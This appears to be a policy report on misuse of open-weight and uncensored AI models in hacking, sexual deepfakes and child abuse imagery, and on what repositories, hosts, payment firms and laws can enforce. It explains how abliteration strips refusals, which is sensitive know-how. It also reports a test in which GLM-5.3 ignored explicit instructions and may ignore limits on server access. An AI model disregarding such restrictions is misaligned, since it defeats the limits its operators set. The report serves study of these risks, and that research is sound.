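Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed in October that there was little public evidence of serious attacks a month after GLM-5.3's release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster and fits the limits of the tests, but it is only weak evidence that few attacks were happening. A month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, for the victim to discover it and for anyone to trace it to a particular model. Many victims never publish the details, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

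In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but that none were novel and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

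This partly answers Lambert. The NCSC's report suggests that open models give criminals some help, though his doubts that they have led to new kinds of attack still look reasonable. Attacks don't have to be original to do damage, as the example of the invented gang shows, and many organisations don't follow good security practice.

It is much less clear how much of the rise is due to open models. The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing is weak evidence because some attackers were using resold access instead. Resold access also lowers the marginal uplift of open models, because a criminal who lost one could switch to the other. However, the operator of a guarded model can find and close a resold account, while nobody can revoke access to a model that has already been downloaded.

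Attackers have also found a way to make victims pay for the computing power that the largest models need. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud servers.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that it can also help people secure their systems.

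Timing largely determines whether such tools help defenders or attackers more. A defender who finds a flaw first must still write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, whereas an open release gives both sides the tool on the same day unless the developer arranges early access, as Z.ai did for its security partners for two weeks.

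However, when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model, guarded commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2.

The case is strong evidence that defenders need a model that will work with malicious code at short notice. It is weaker evidence that they need an uncensored model, because Hugging Face didn't need one. GLM-5.2 still had its refusal training, but that doesn't stop it from helping with technical tasks that have no stated harmful purpose, such as an honest investigation. Abliteration would mainly have made it more likely to help people who say they want to do harm, and an investigator has no reason to say that.

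Better vetting could solve part of the problem. A company already approved for something like Anthropic's Defense Access tier would probably have got further with Claude than Hugging Face did with ordinary commercial models. But many organisations don't think about such programmes until after a break-in, when waiting for approval would delay their response. An operator could reduce the delay by approving urgent requests provisionally and checking the applicant's work afterwards, though criminals would try to pose as victims.

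Open models would still have some advantages even if vetting were fast. An investigator may be handling stolen passwords and customers' private data, and a model on the company's own servers keeps them there. No one can withdraw that model halfway through the work, either. Withdrawal is a realistic concern after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026, especially for defenders outside the United States. AISI, which takes the risks of open models seriously, lists private hosting and protection from unwanted changes among their benefits.

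Closed models are more capable than open ones. A vetted defender can use a model about six months ahead of anything an ordinary criminal can download, and operators have been making these versions more useful. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialist GPT-5.5-Cyber both more capable and more permissive. The same article notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs Mythos finds without it, and that the security company Aisle says its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle is advertising its product, but if the claim is even partly true, good tools and expertise can partly make up for a weaker model. That would help both skilled defenders and skilled attackers who rely on open models.

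Defenders who choose GLM-5.3 should be careful how much they let it do by itself. In one test, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. It may also ignore rules about which servers it can access. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it wider access.

Public tests of open models are useful even to defenders who never run the models themselves. Large organisations have more software flaws than they have time to fix, so they usually start with those that are technically severe or that criminals are already exploiting. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests also considering which flaws an open model has exploited in tests. A company would check whether it uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it over the internet and whether it has installed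 the patch, then decide how urgent the problem is. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. It also warns against postponing a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, which is a sensible precaution given its own first run of GLM-5.3.

These tests go out of date quickly. On 2 October, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, which by then was no longer Z.ai's latest model, and its results for GLM-5.3 four weeks later were very different.

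An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors. It recommends that they concentrate on strengthening computer systems, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The advice to strengthen systems is sound, and the NCSC's finding that basic precautions would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks supports it. But the time the article anticipates hasn't come yet, because the strongest open models still need far more hardware than most people own and remain months behind the best closed ones. Strengthening systems is slow, so even a temporary delay in attackers' access gives defenders time to do more of it.

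## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Delaying access helps much less against fake sexual images, because people can't install a patch that stops others misusing their photographs. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. When it is sexual and the person hasn't agreed to it, researchers call it non-consensual intimate imagery.

In biology or hacking, a model's answer is only a step towards harm, because the pathogen still has to grow or the exploit still has to work. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim as soon as someone shares it, and producing sexual images of children is a crime in Britain whether or not anyone shares them. The maker also needs no expertise to see whether a picture looks real, whereas novices in the biology trial couldn't tell when a model had given them the wrong genetic sequence.

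A sexual deepfake or child abuse image only has to be convincing, so the model that makes it doesn't have to match the best closed models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial services. Yet analysts at the foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, say that AI-generated material is often indistinguishable from photographs. Sometimes they recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and that the scene never happened. Models that produce such images run on ordinary home computers.

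The lag in open models probably gave some protection against fake video. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Many more open video models became available in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The timing doesn't prove that those models caused the rise, but it suggests that the protection disappeared within about a year, once open models were good enough.

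The foundation rejects the argument, made by some people, that wholly synthetic images of children have no victim and could even replace real abuse material. One reason is that offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, so survivors see new images of themselves years later. The foundation also cites a Finnish survey of people who had viewed child abuse material, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children afterwards. The survey wasn't about AI images and can't show that viewing caused the behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea of a safe substitute, and the foundation knows of no evidence that does.

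### Image tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let people use a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined them in *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used GLM-5.2 to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any check on the finished image, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

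The researchers tested whether nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces would produce such images by asking each to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so after one plain request. A letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) two days after the study, describes this as a test of nine Spaces, but the study tested the models behind them. Nine models are too few to show what most image models on the site would do.

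To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. They didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use, and every user got an error message instead of an image. The Spaces received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and people checked a subset.

About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture (roughly 650 requests, or three fifths of the total). Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or around 50, targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, so most targets weren't celebrities, but the researchers couldn't tell how many were real people rather than AI-generated.

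Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that Spaces advertising sexual content would presumably attract more of it. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and because the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would identify users, they can't rule out that a few persistent people made many of the requests. People whom other services have refused also have fewer other tools to choose from than people who want to remove a background. The experiment is much better evidence that abusers quickly find an unfiltered tool than of what Hugging Face's users want in general.

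### Models made to depict one person

A Space edits whatever picture the user supplies, while other models are already built to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the descriptions and other metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 of these ready-made models that anyone could download.

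*Researchers*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since 2022, or about 430 times per model on average, and that 96% of the models depicted identifiable women. As with uncensored language models, there could be far fewer users than downloads. Those users could still have made far more than 15 million images, because each can make any number with one downloaded model.

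The study shows what the models can depict but not what people made with them, and some users may have wanted a harmless portrait of a film star. The study also covers only public repositories, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* warns that the results may be "the tip of the iceberg". People who make models of child abuse victims have good reason not to post them publicly, where researchers could count them.

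### Child abuse material and open models

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal child abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports a 40% increase, but that compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050.

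These counts depend partly on where analysts looked and what the public reported, and they miss anything on private computers or in encrypted chats. AI material was still a small share of all the child abuse material the foundation dealt with in 2025, but about 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

Reports from children have also increased. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says that a British service for removing such images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

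The foundation calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. These models run privately, without moderation, and users can adapt them. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims.

Analysts also saw forum members warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine. Some forums ban people who try to use these services for this purpose. Members worry that a company could keep their requests and help the police identify them. Account monitoring therefore seems to deter these offenders from commercial services, but it also drives them to tools that nobody monitors. Skilled hackers, by contrast, have often stayed on guarded services despite the risk of a ban.

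The foundation doesn't publish a breakdown of images by the tool that made them. Its evidence about tools comes largely from what offenders write to each other on dark-web forums, which attract people who are unusually careful about anonymity. Analysts also find sellers advertising AI-generated abuse images on the open web, and chatbot sites that host such images. "Tool of choice" is a credible description of what committed offenders use, but it may not apply to people who act on impulse.

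### Grok's eleven days

Grok is a closed model, and xAI could have stopped it from undressing people in images at any time. In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave users a one-click Grok button for editing any image posted there. Use of the feature surged on 29 December.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of realistic-looking people on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and, using an AI tool, found 12,995 sexualised images of realistic-looking people. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone would allow a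 range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The main weakness is the definition of "sexualised", which includes anyone in underwear or swimwear, so an image of a fictional woman in a swimsuit would count. The Center didn't see the requests or the original pictures, so it couldn't tell how many images showed a real person who hadn't consented. Some certainly showed real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. The 3 million figure is therefore more an upper limit on the abuse in those 11 days than an estimate of it, and the 23,000 figure isn't a count of images that meet the legal definition of child abuse material.

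The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives another count, attributed to the *New York Times* and the Center, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly (2026), 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women.

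Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). On 26 January, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) also mentions regulatory action in Malaysia and Indonesia.

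X had already changed the feature by then. On 9 January it restricted image editing to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits on editing images to undress people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the second change but kept its investigation open. Restricting editing to paying users was a weak measure because a subscription doesn't stop anyone from making an abusive image, though it probably reduced the number of users and gave X payment details for those who remained. The Center's count ends on 8 January, so it doesn't measure the effect of either change.

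### Changing a service and recalling a file

X took 11 days to introduce its first restriction and 16 to introduce its second, which is slow for a company that controlled the feature. At the Center's estimated rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. Testing the feature before launch would probably have revealed the problem. But when X did act, the new settings applied to every user of the feature at once.

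Nobody can do the same to a model on someone's computer. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. That number is about a seventh of the Oxford count. When Transformer's journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of celebrity deepfake models, the company removed some but not all of them, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

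Spaces are easier to control because Hugging Face can switch one off for everyone. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' project page for the study, reports that in August the group built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, and found such Spaces on Hugging Face. The page doesn't give an error rate, but Hugging Face could evidently look for these Spaces itself instead of waiting for complaints.

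Changes to a service or repository do not remove the images that people have already made. Victims of Grok's edits still have to find and report each copy, just as they would if someone had made the images on a home computer.

### Where the uplift comes from

The usual measure of marginal uplift, the change in one person's chance of success, works badly here. Someone who already has a suitable image model will almost always succeed, so a newer model barely raises that chance. The greater danger is that more people try and each makes more images.

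| Route | What it offers an abuser | What can still stop new images |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on a home computer | Privacy, and the ability to adapt the model to a particular victim | Almost nothing after download, short of seizing the computer |
| App or Space that runs a model for its users | No need for skill or hardware | The app's operator or its host can filter requests or close it |
| Closed service with loose settings | A tool already in front of millions of people | The operator can change the settings for everyone |

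Nobody has measured each route's share of the harm, and it can't be calculated from the existing counts because they measure different things. The Grok figure covers every sexualised image in a sample of the service's output, including images of people in bikinis. The Internet Watch Foundation counts only illegal images that its analysts found, and Hawkins and colleagues counted models, not images. Together, the counts still suggest that each route matters most for a different group of people.

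Open models probably help committed child abuse offenders most, because they want privacy and models of particular children. Stricter filters on commercial services would do little to stop them, since many already avoid those services. A new open image model is little help to someone whose old one works, unless it adds a new ability, as the video models did in 2025.

Apps matter more for people who would never set up a model themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that undress people in photographs, and 11 boys had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. A schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate will probably use whatever is easiest. Bouchaud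 and Semenzin say that abusers usually use a cloud service to generate the images instead of running a model themselves.

Open models also account for some of this uplift, because an app built on one doesn't depend on an account that the model's developer could close. It is hard to say how many undressing apps use open models, because their operators have little reason to disclose it. When an app is closed, its users lose the tool, but an operator who still has the model can open another app under a new name.

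Grok produced the largest documented volume of sexual deepfakes without anyone downloading a model. If it had refused, some of its users would have gone to an undressing app or a Space, but they would probably have made far fewer than 190 images a minute. Many had come across a button beside a photograph, on a site where their friends could see the result. For people like that, a closed service with loose settings can enable more abuse than an open model they would never have installed.

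## What repositories, hosts and payment firms can enforce

Many abusers use whatever tool is most convenient, so companies that make a model easy to find, run or pay for have some influence over misuse. The main ones are repositories, registries, inference providers and payment companies, and each sees a different part of the activity.

| Company | What it can see | What it can do | How people get around it |
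|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face or GitHub | Files, descriptions and uploaders' accounts | Delete files and close accounts | Upload again under a new name or on another site |
| Registry, such as Ollama | Which listed models people download | Take a model off its list | Load the file from another source |
| Inference provider | Payment details, amount of use and each prompt while answering it | Filter requests, check identities and close accounts | Switch hosts or run the model themselves |
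| Payment company | Who is selling and how much customers pay | Refuse to handle a site's payments | Pay another way or use a free site |

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face bans some content outright. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the rules in August 2026 by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, lists all sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. The service's *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* adds sexual content made without consent and the exposure of other people's private information. According to Stokel-Walker, the policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

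Before uploaders post a model, they must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this duty for all account holders after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns, and the regulator can now take action if the company ignores breaches. Read literally, the duty could rule out most uncensored text models, because their producers have removed the main safeguard against writing terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face still hosts thousands of these models, so it evidently doesn't interpret the duty that way.

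Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allowed the company to remove content at its sole discretion and close accounts with or without cause. But the basic details it asked new users for were an email address, a username and a full name, all of which a banned uploader can invent.

The ban on hacking models is hard to apply because it depends on what a model was "designed" for. Removing a model's refusals allows it to write malware, along with everything else it would have refused, but the person who removed them may not have had malware in mind. The GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face took down in October had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. The same uploader kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, with a nearly identical name that didn't mention offensive cyber, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. If the two models were as similar as their names,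 the takedown did more to stop a model being advertised for hacking than to limit access to its abilities.

Even differences in advertising don't explain which models Hugging Face left up. Stokel-Walker found another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working keyloggers and ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others. It also removed only some of the celebrity deepfake models that journalists reported to it, though Transformer considered all of them violations of the policy.

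Hugging Face could test models instead of relying on their labels. eSafety's *Hugging Face* describes how another company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code and users see the results before they download. These scans can't detect missing refusals, because abliteration adds no malicious code to the file. Hugging Face could detect them by asking each model a few dozen harmful questions and checking whether it refuses.

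10a Labs found 17,727 repositories that might have contained uncensored models. Asking each model 50 questions, as Sokhansanj did, would produce about 886,000 answers. These would cost less than $6,000 at the price abliteration.ai charges for a much larger model, not counting the expense of loading thousands of models one after another. The bigger obstacle is that Hugging Face would first have to decide whether a model that refuses almost nothing breaks its rules.

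Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the small web apps, because it can run them on its own machines. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools. It had also reportedly said that it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

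That may be true of a universal filter, since a Space can run almost any program and needn't handle prompts in a standard way. But Hugging Face can find the worst Spaces without one, as the prototype from Bouchaud and Semenzin's group showed.

Hugging Face could also require image Spaces to check each finished picture. The few that already did mostly used a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, so their programmers didn't have to build one. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. These posts are ordinary text, so the company could look for them with a keyword search.

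Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face, has little commercial reason to want a broad purge of models from the site. It makes the chips that run many AI models, so it benefits when more people run their own. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia led a new alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence and signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Nvidia could still delete models advertised for crime while opposing such a ban, and it has a reputation to protect.

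### Removing copies and the tools that make them

Under Hugging Face's 2022 terms, anyone who posted a public model gave every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute it through the site. These copies keep models available after the originals are deleted. Hugging Face also stated that when it closed an account, it wouldn't delete copies other users had made.

A repository can remove more files by targeting the few large redistributors than by targeting producers. When 10a Labs collected its data, the 22 most prolific producers had posted fewer than 1,100 originals in total, while the top three redistributors held about four times as many copies.

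Closing a redistributor's account can also remove many harmless models. RichardErkhov, one of the top three redistributors, had 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, or about one in 70. Deleting individual models would be fairer but slower. Hugging Face could find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, but compressing a model differently changes its hash.

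The descriptions are more useful for finding altered copies. 10a Labs identified the underlying model family for all but 6.3% of the repositories, so most uploaders evidently aren't hiding it. They might start hiding it if Hugging Face used that information to delete their work.

Ollama's registry is another place to intervene. 10a Labs found references to Ollama in the instructions for 43% of the applications it studied, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family powered 499 applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's availability in Ollama's registry. If Ollama removed Dolphin from the registry, the usual installation command would fail for new users, but people who already had the model would be unaffected.

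A programmer could repair the application by changing the model's name or pointing to a file on another site, but even minor obstacles like this seem to matter. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, as Ollama made the models easier to install. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, and some of the applications that mention it may use files from elsewhere. Still, removing a few popular names from a registry would probably inconvenience more people than deleting hundreds of obscure models from a repository.

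GitHub hosts both tools that remove refusals and applications that use the resulting models. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects that encourage people to use AI for child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its creators have configured and marketed it. An app advertised for making fake nude images of classmates is easy to judge, but Heretic is much harder because it removes refusals in general, and its author, Weidmann, says only that it turns a model into "an answering machine".

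Deleting finished uncensored models has a limited effect as long as people can get Heretic, because they can quickly make new ones. According to WYSU, Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available to the public if sites like Hugging Face take down abliterated models. It makes sense for him to plan ahead, because a tool that people find through one or two large sites depends on those sites' rules. Moving Heretic would be easy, since the program is tiny compared with the models it changes.

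### What inference providers could require

An inference provider has much more control than a repository because every request passes through its computers. It could start with a filter that is on by default, stores nothing and blocks requests about a short list of subjects, such as ransomware and nerve agents. Customers with a legitimate reason to ask about those subjects could apply to have the filter relaxed.

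A provider can use logs to detect a project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests, but thieves could steal the stored private conversations. The provider could instead keep only the requests its filter flagged, or just count them for each account. An account with one flagged request in a thousand probably belongs to a curious or unlucky customer, while an account with 300 in a thousand deserves a closer look.

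The provider can't tell a criminal from a penetration tester by the count alone, so it would then have to ask who the customer is and what the work is for.

Providers could also do more checks on heavy users of uncensored models. At abliteration.ai's October prices, $10 buys about 1,500 questions with answers of typical length, and $10,000 buys about 1.5 million. It seems reasonable to ask a customer spending $10,000 for a company name, a description of the work and whether they are reselling access. Banks routinely ask business customers similar questions.

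A spending threshold would mostly catch bulk abuse, such as phishing campaigns and automated hacking. It would miss someone who needs only 20 good answers about a pathogen, so the most dangerous subjects need a filter or a check for every customer. People could also stay below the threshold by opening several accounts, although shared payment details might reveal the link.

A provider could require resellers to attach a code to each user's requests. The code wouldn't reveal the user's name, but it would let the provider block one abuser without cutting off everyone else.

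One strict host can't achieve much if a router like the one AllModels runs automatically sends customers' requests to other hosts. The router would be a better place for identity checks, because customers of several hosts go through it. People can also rent a computer in a data centre and install the model on it. The rental company knows who paid and how long they rented the computer, but usually not what they asked the model. Renting a computer takes more money and skill than using a hosted model, so it is more realistic for an organised gang than for a teenager.

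Some evidence suggests that pressure on hosts works. After a formal warning from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, a British company blocked Australians from three of the world's most widely used undressing services, which had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The regulator expects this to protect schoolchildren but hasn't published figures on abuse since the change. Some visitors have probably found another service or disguised their location, but teenagers acting on impulse may not bother.

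### Payment companies and Civitai

A payment company knows which site a customer paid and how much, but not what the customer typed. It can't block individual harmful requests, so its main power is to refuse to work with a site unless the site changes its rules.

404 Media reports that in early May 2025 Civitai told its users that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content policy. Users began organising an archive on Discord. Later that month, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people but gave uploaders a short time before removing them. The archiving effort sped up, and many of the models ended up on Hugging Face.

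The 5,000 or so reuploads were far fewer than the models of identifiable people that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on the two sites before the ban, so many of Civitai's models probably never reappeared on Hugging Face. Some may have gone to private collections or other sites. The available counts don't show how many became unavailable or whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban.

Civitai's notice period gave the archivists time to copy the banned models. A site in the same position could hide such models from the public immediately and let each uploader retrieve only their own files.

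Hosting the reuploaded models fits poorly with Hugging Face's stated principles. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Few of the people depicted are likely to have agreed to a model that lets strangers generate any picture of them they want.

Payment companies have less influence over Hugging Face than they had over Civitai. Hugging Face has paid accounts, but nobody needs a card to download a public model. If it lost card payments, its business customers would be affected first.

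A host like abliteration.ai is more exposed to pressure from payment firms because it charges customers through Stripe. Payment firms have long been wary of sexual material, but a company that sells uncensored text looks much like any other software business, so they might not notice a problem until there is a scandal. A host that lost its card payments could switch to cryptocurrency, though it would probably lose many casual customers.

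### Lawful users and private power

Stricter rules would also affect people with legitimate reasons to use uncensored models, such as courts and security researchers. After Hugging Face's break-in, Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, advised other companies to set up an open model on their own computers before they need one. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so an organisation that does this keeps its copy if a repository later deletes the original, as would a criminal who had downloaded it.

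An ordinary open-weight model was enough for Hugging Face's investigation, and people who need an uncensored model could get one through a vetted programme. Hobbyists and independent researchers would be worse off, because they often lack the paperwork that such programmes require.

Another objection is that private companies would be deciding what people may say or read. This is a serious problem when the rules are open-ended. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to restrict further, unspecified kinds of content if AI creates new risks. Users can complain to the company or take a dispute to a certified outside body, but a decision is hard to challenge if the company won't explain it. Narrow rules and published reasons for each removal would answer much of this objection.

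Payment companies are a worse choice for this role. They are further from the content, and an uploader whose model is removed at a payment processor's demand has no relationship with it and probably no way to appeal. Their influence is easier to defend when they enforce a clear legal ban than when they set the limits of lawful speech.

Experts disagree about where to draw the line. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everyone. Evidence from Ollama and Civitai supports Woodward's distinction, since many people seem to use whatever is easiest to get.

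### Where activity goes

Strict enforcement could also push people towards places that are harder to monitor. *LibreAGI* describes an archive of mostly abliterated models that is preparing for this. People can join only by application or invitation, and members who share a model with one remaining copy earn four times the usual credit. The collection was about 936 gigabytes at the end of November 2026, small enough to fit on one ordinary hard drive.

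The archive shows that some users expect removals and could preserve popular models. It isn't yet evidence of displacement, because all 30 of the repositories it copied from were still openly available on Hugging Face on 1 December. A club that vets its members will also reach far fewer people than a public website that anyone can search. If most users moved from the website to the club, fewer people would have easy access, though committed users would lose almost nothing.

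A purge would also make it harder for researchers to repeat earlier counts of uncensored models, since Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and 10a Labs all relied on public pages for theirs. Criminal investigators would lose less, because those pages don't show what anyone does with a model.

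## Laws and government policy on open and modified models

Repositories and payment companies mostly write their own rules and can drop them at any time. Laws are harder to drop, but they must specify who has to comply. For an open-weight model, that could be the original developer, the person who removed the refusals, the company that hosts the modified model or the user, and each may be in a different country.

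The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and people around the world have already copied them. The table therefore shows whether each rule could affect copies already downloaded, and whether it could affect models first released abroad.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to act | Copies already downloaded | Models first released abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The original developer, and very rarely a modifier | No practical effect | Covered if the developer offers them in the EU |
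| US testing framework | Developers of leading closed American models, voluntarily | No effect | No effect |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Developers above a computing threshold | Could restrict some people's use, but can't delete files | Covered on paper if the developer does business in the US |
| US House chairmen's proposals | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Those organisations would have to stop using them | The same |
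| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Removes images, not models | The same |
| British offence on child abuse image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Possession is a crime | Covered once someone in Britain has a copy |
| China's draft export controls | Chinese exporters | Exempt | Could delay the next Chinese release |

### The European Union's open-source exemption

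The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

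Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to do the first two. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights must be public. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does a model the developer charges for.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A competent test of an open-weight model would have to include removing its refusals, since someone else is certain to do so.

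A developer who trains efficiently can publish a strong open model that falls below this limit and doesn't trigger the presumption. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the 2024 model on which it built R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. Newer models are probably larger, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit because of its abilities or its number of users.

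### Why removing refusals doesn't make someone a provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Take an invented model with 24 billion parameters, the same size as the Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned, and suppose its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

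*6 × 24 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations*

A third of this is about 4.8 × 10²³. Now suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 10,000 conversations with the refusals taken out, each 1,000 tokens long:

*6 × 24 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations*

That is about 1/330,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the hobbyist would have to train the model on more than 3 trillion tokens.

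Abliteration takes even less compute because it involves no training. The user runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model to find the refusal pattern. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand prompts of 100 tokens would need about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. An automated tool that repeated the whole process a thousand times to find the best edit would use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

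If the hobbyist doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The fine-tuning is also below this threshold, by a factor of about 23,000.

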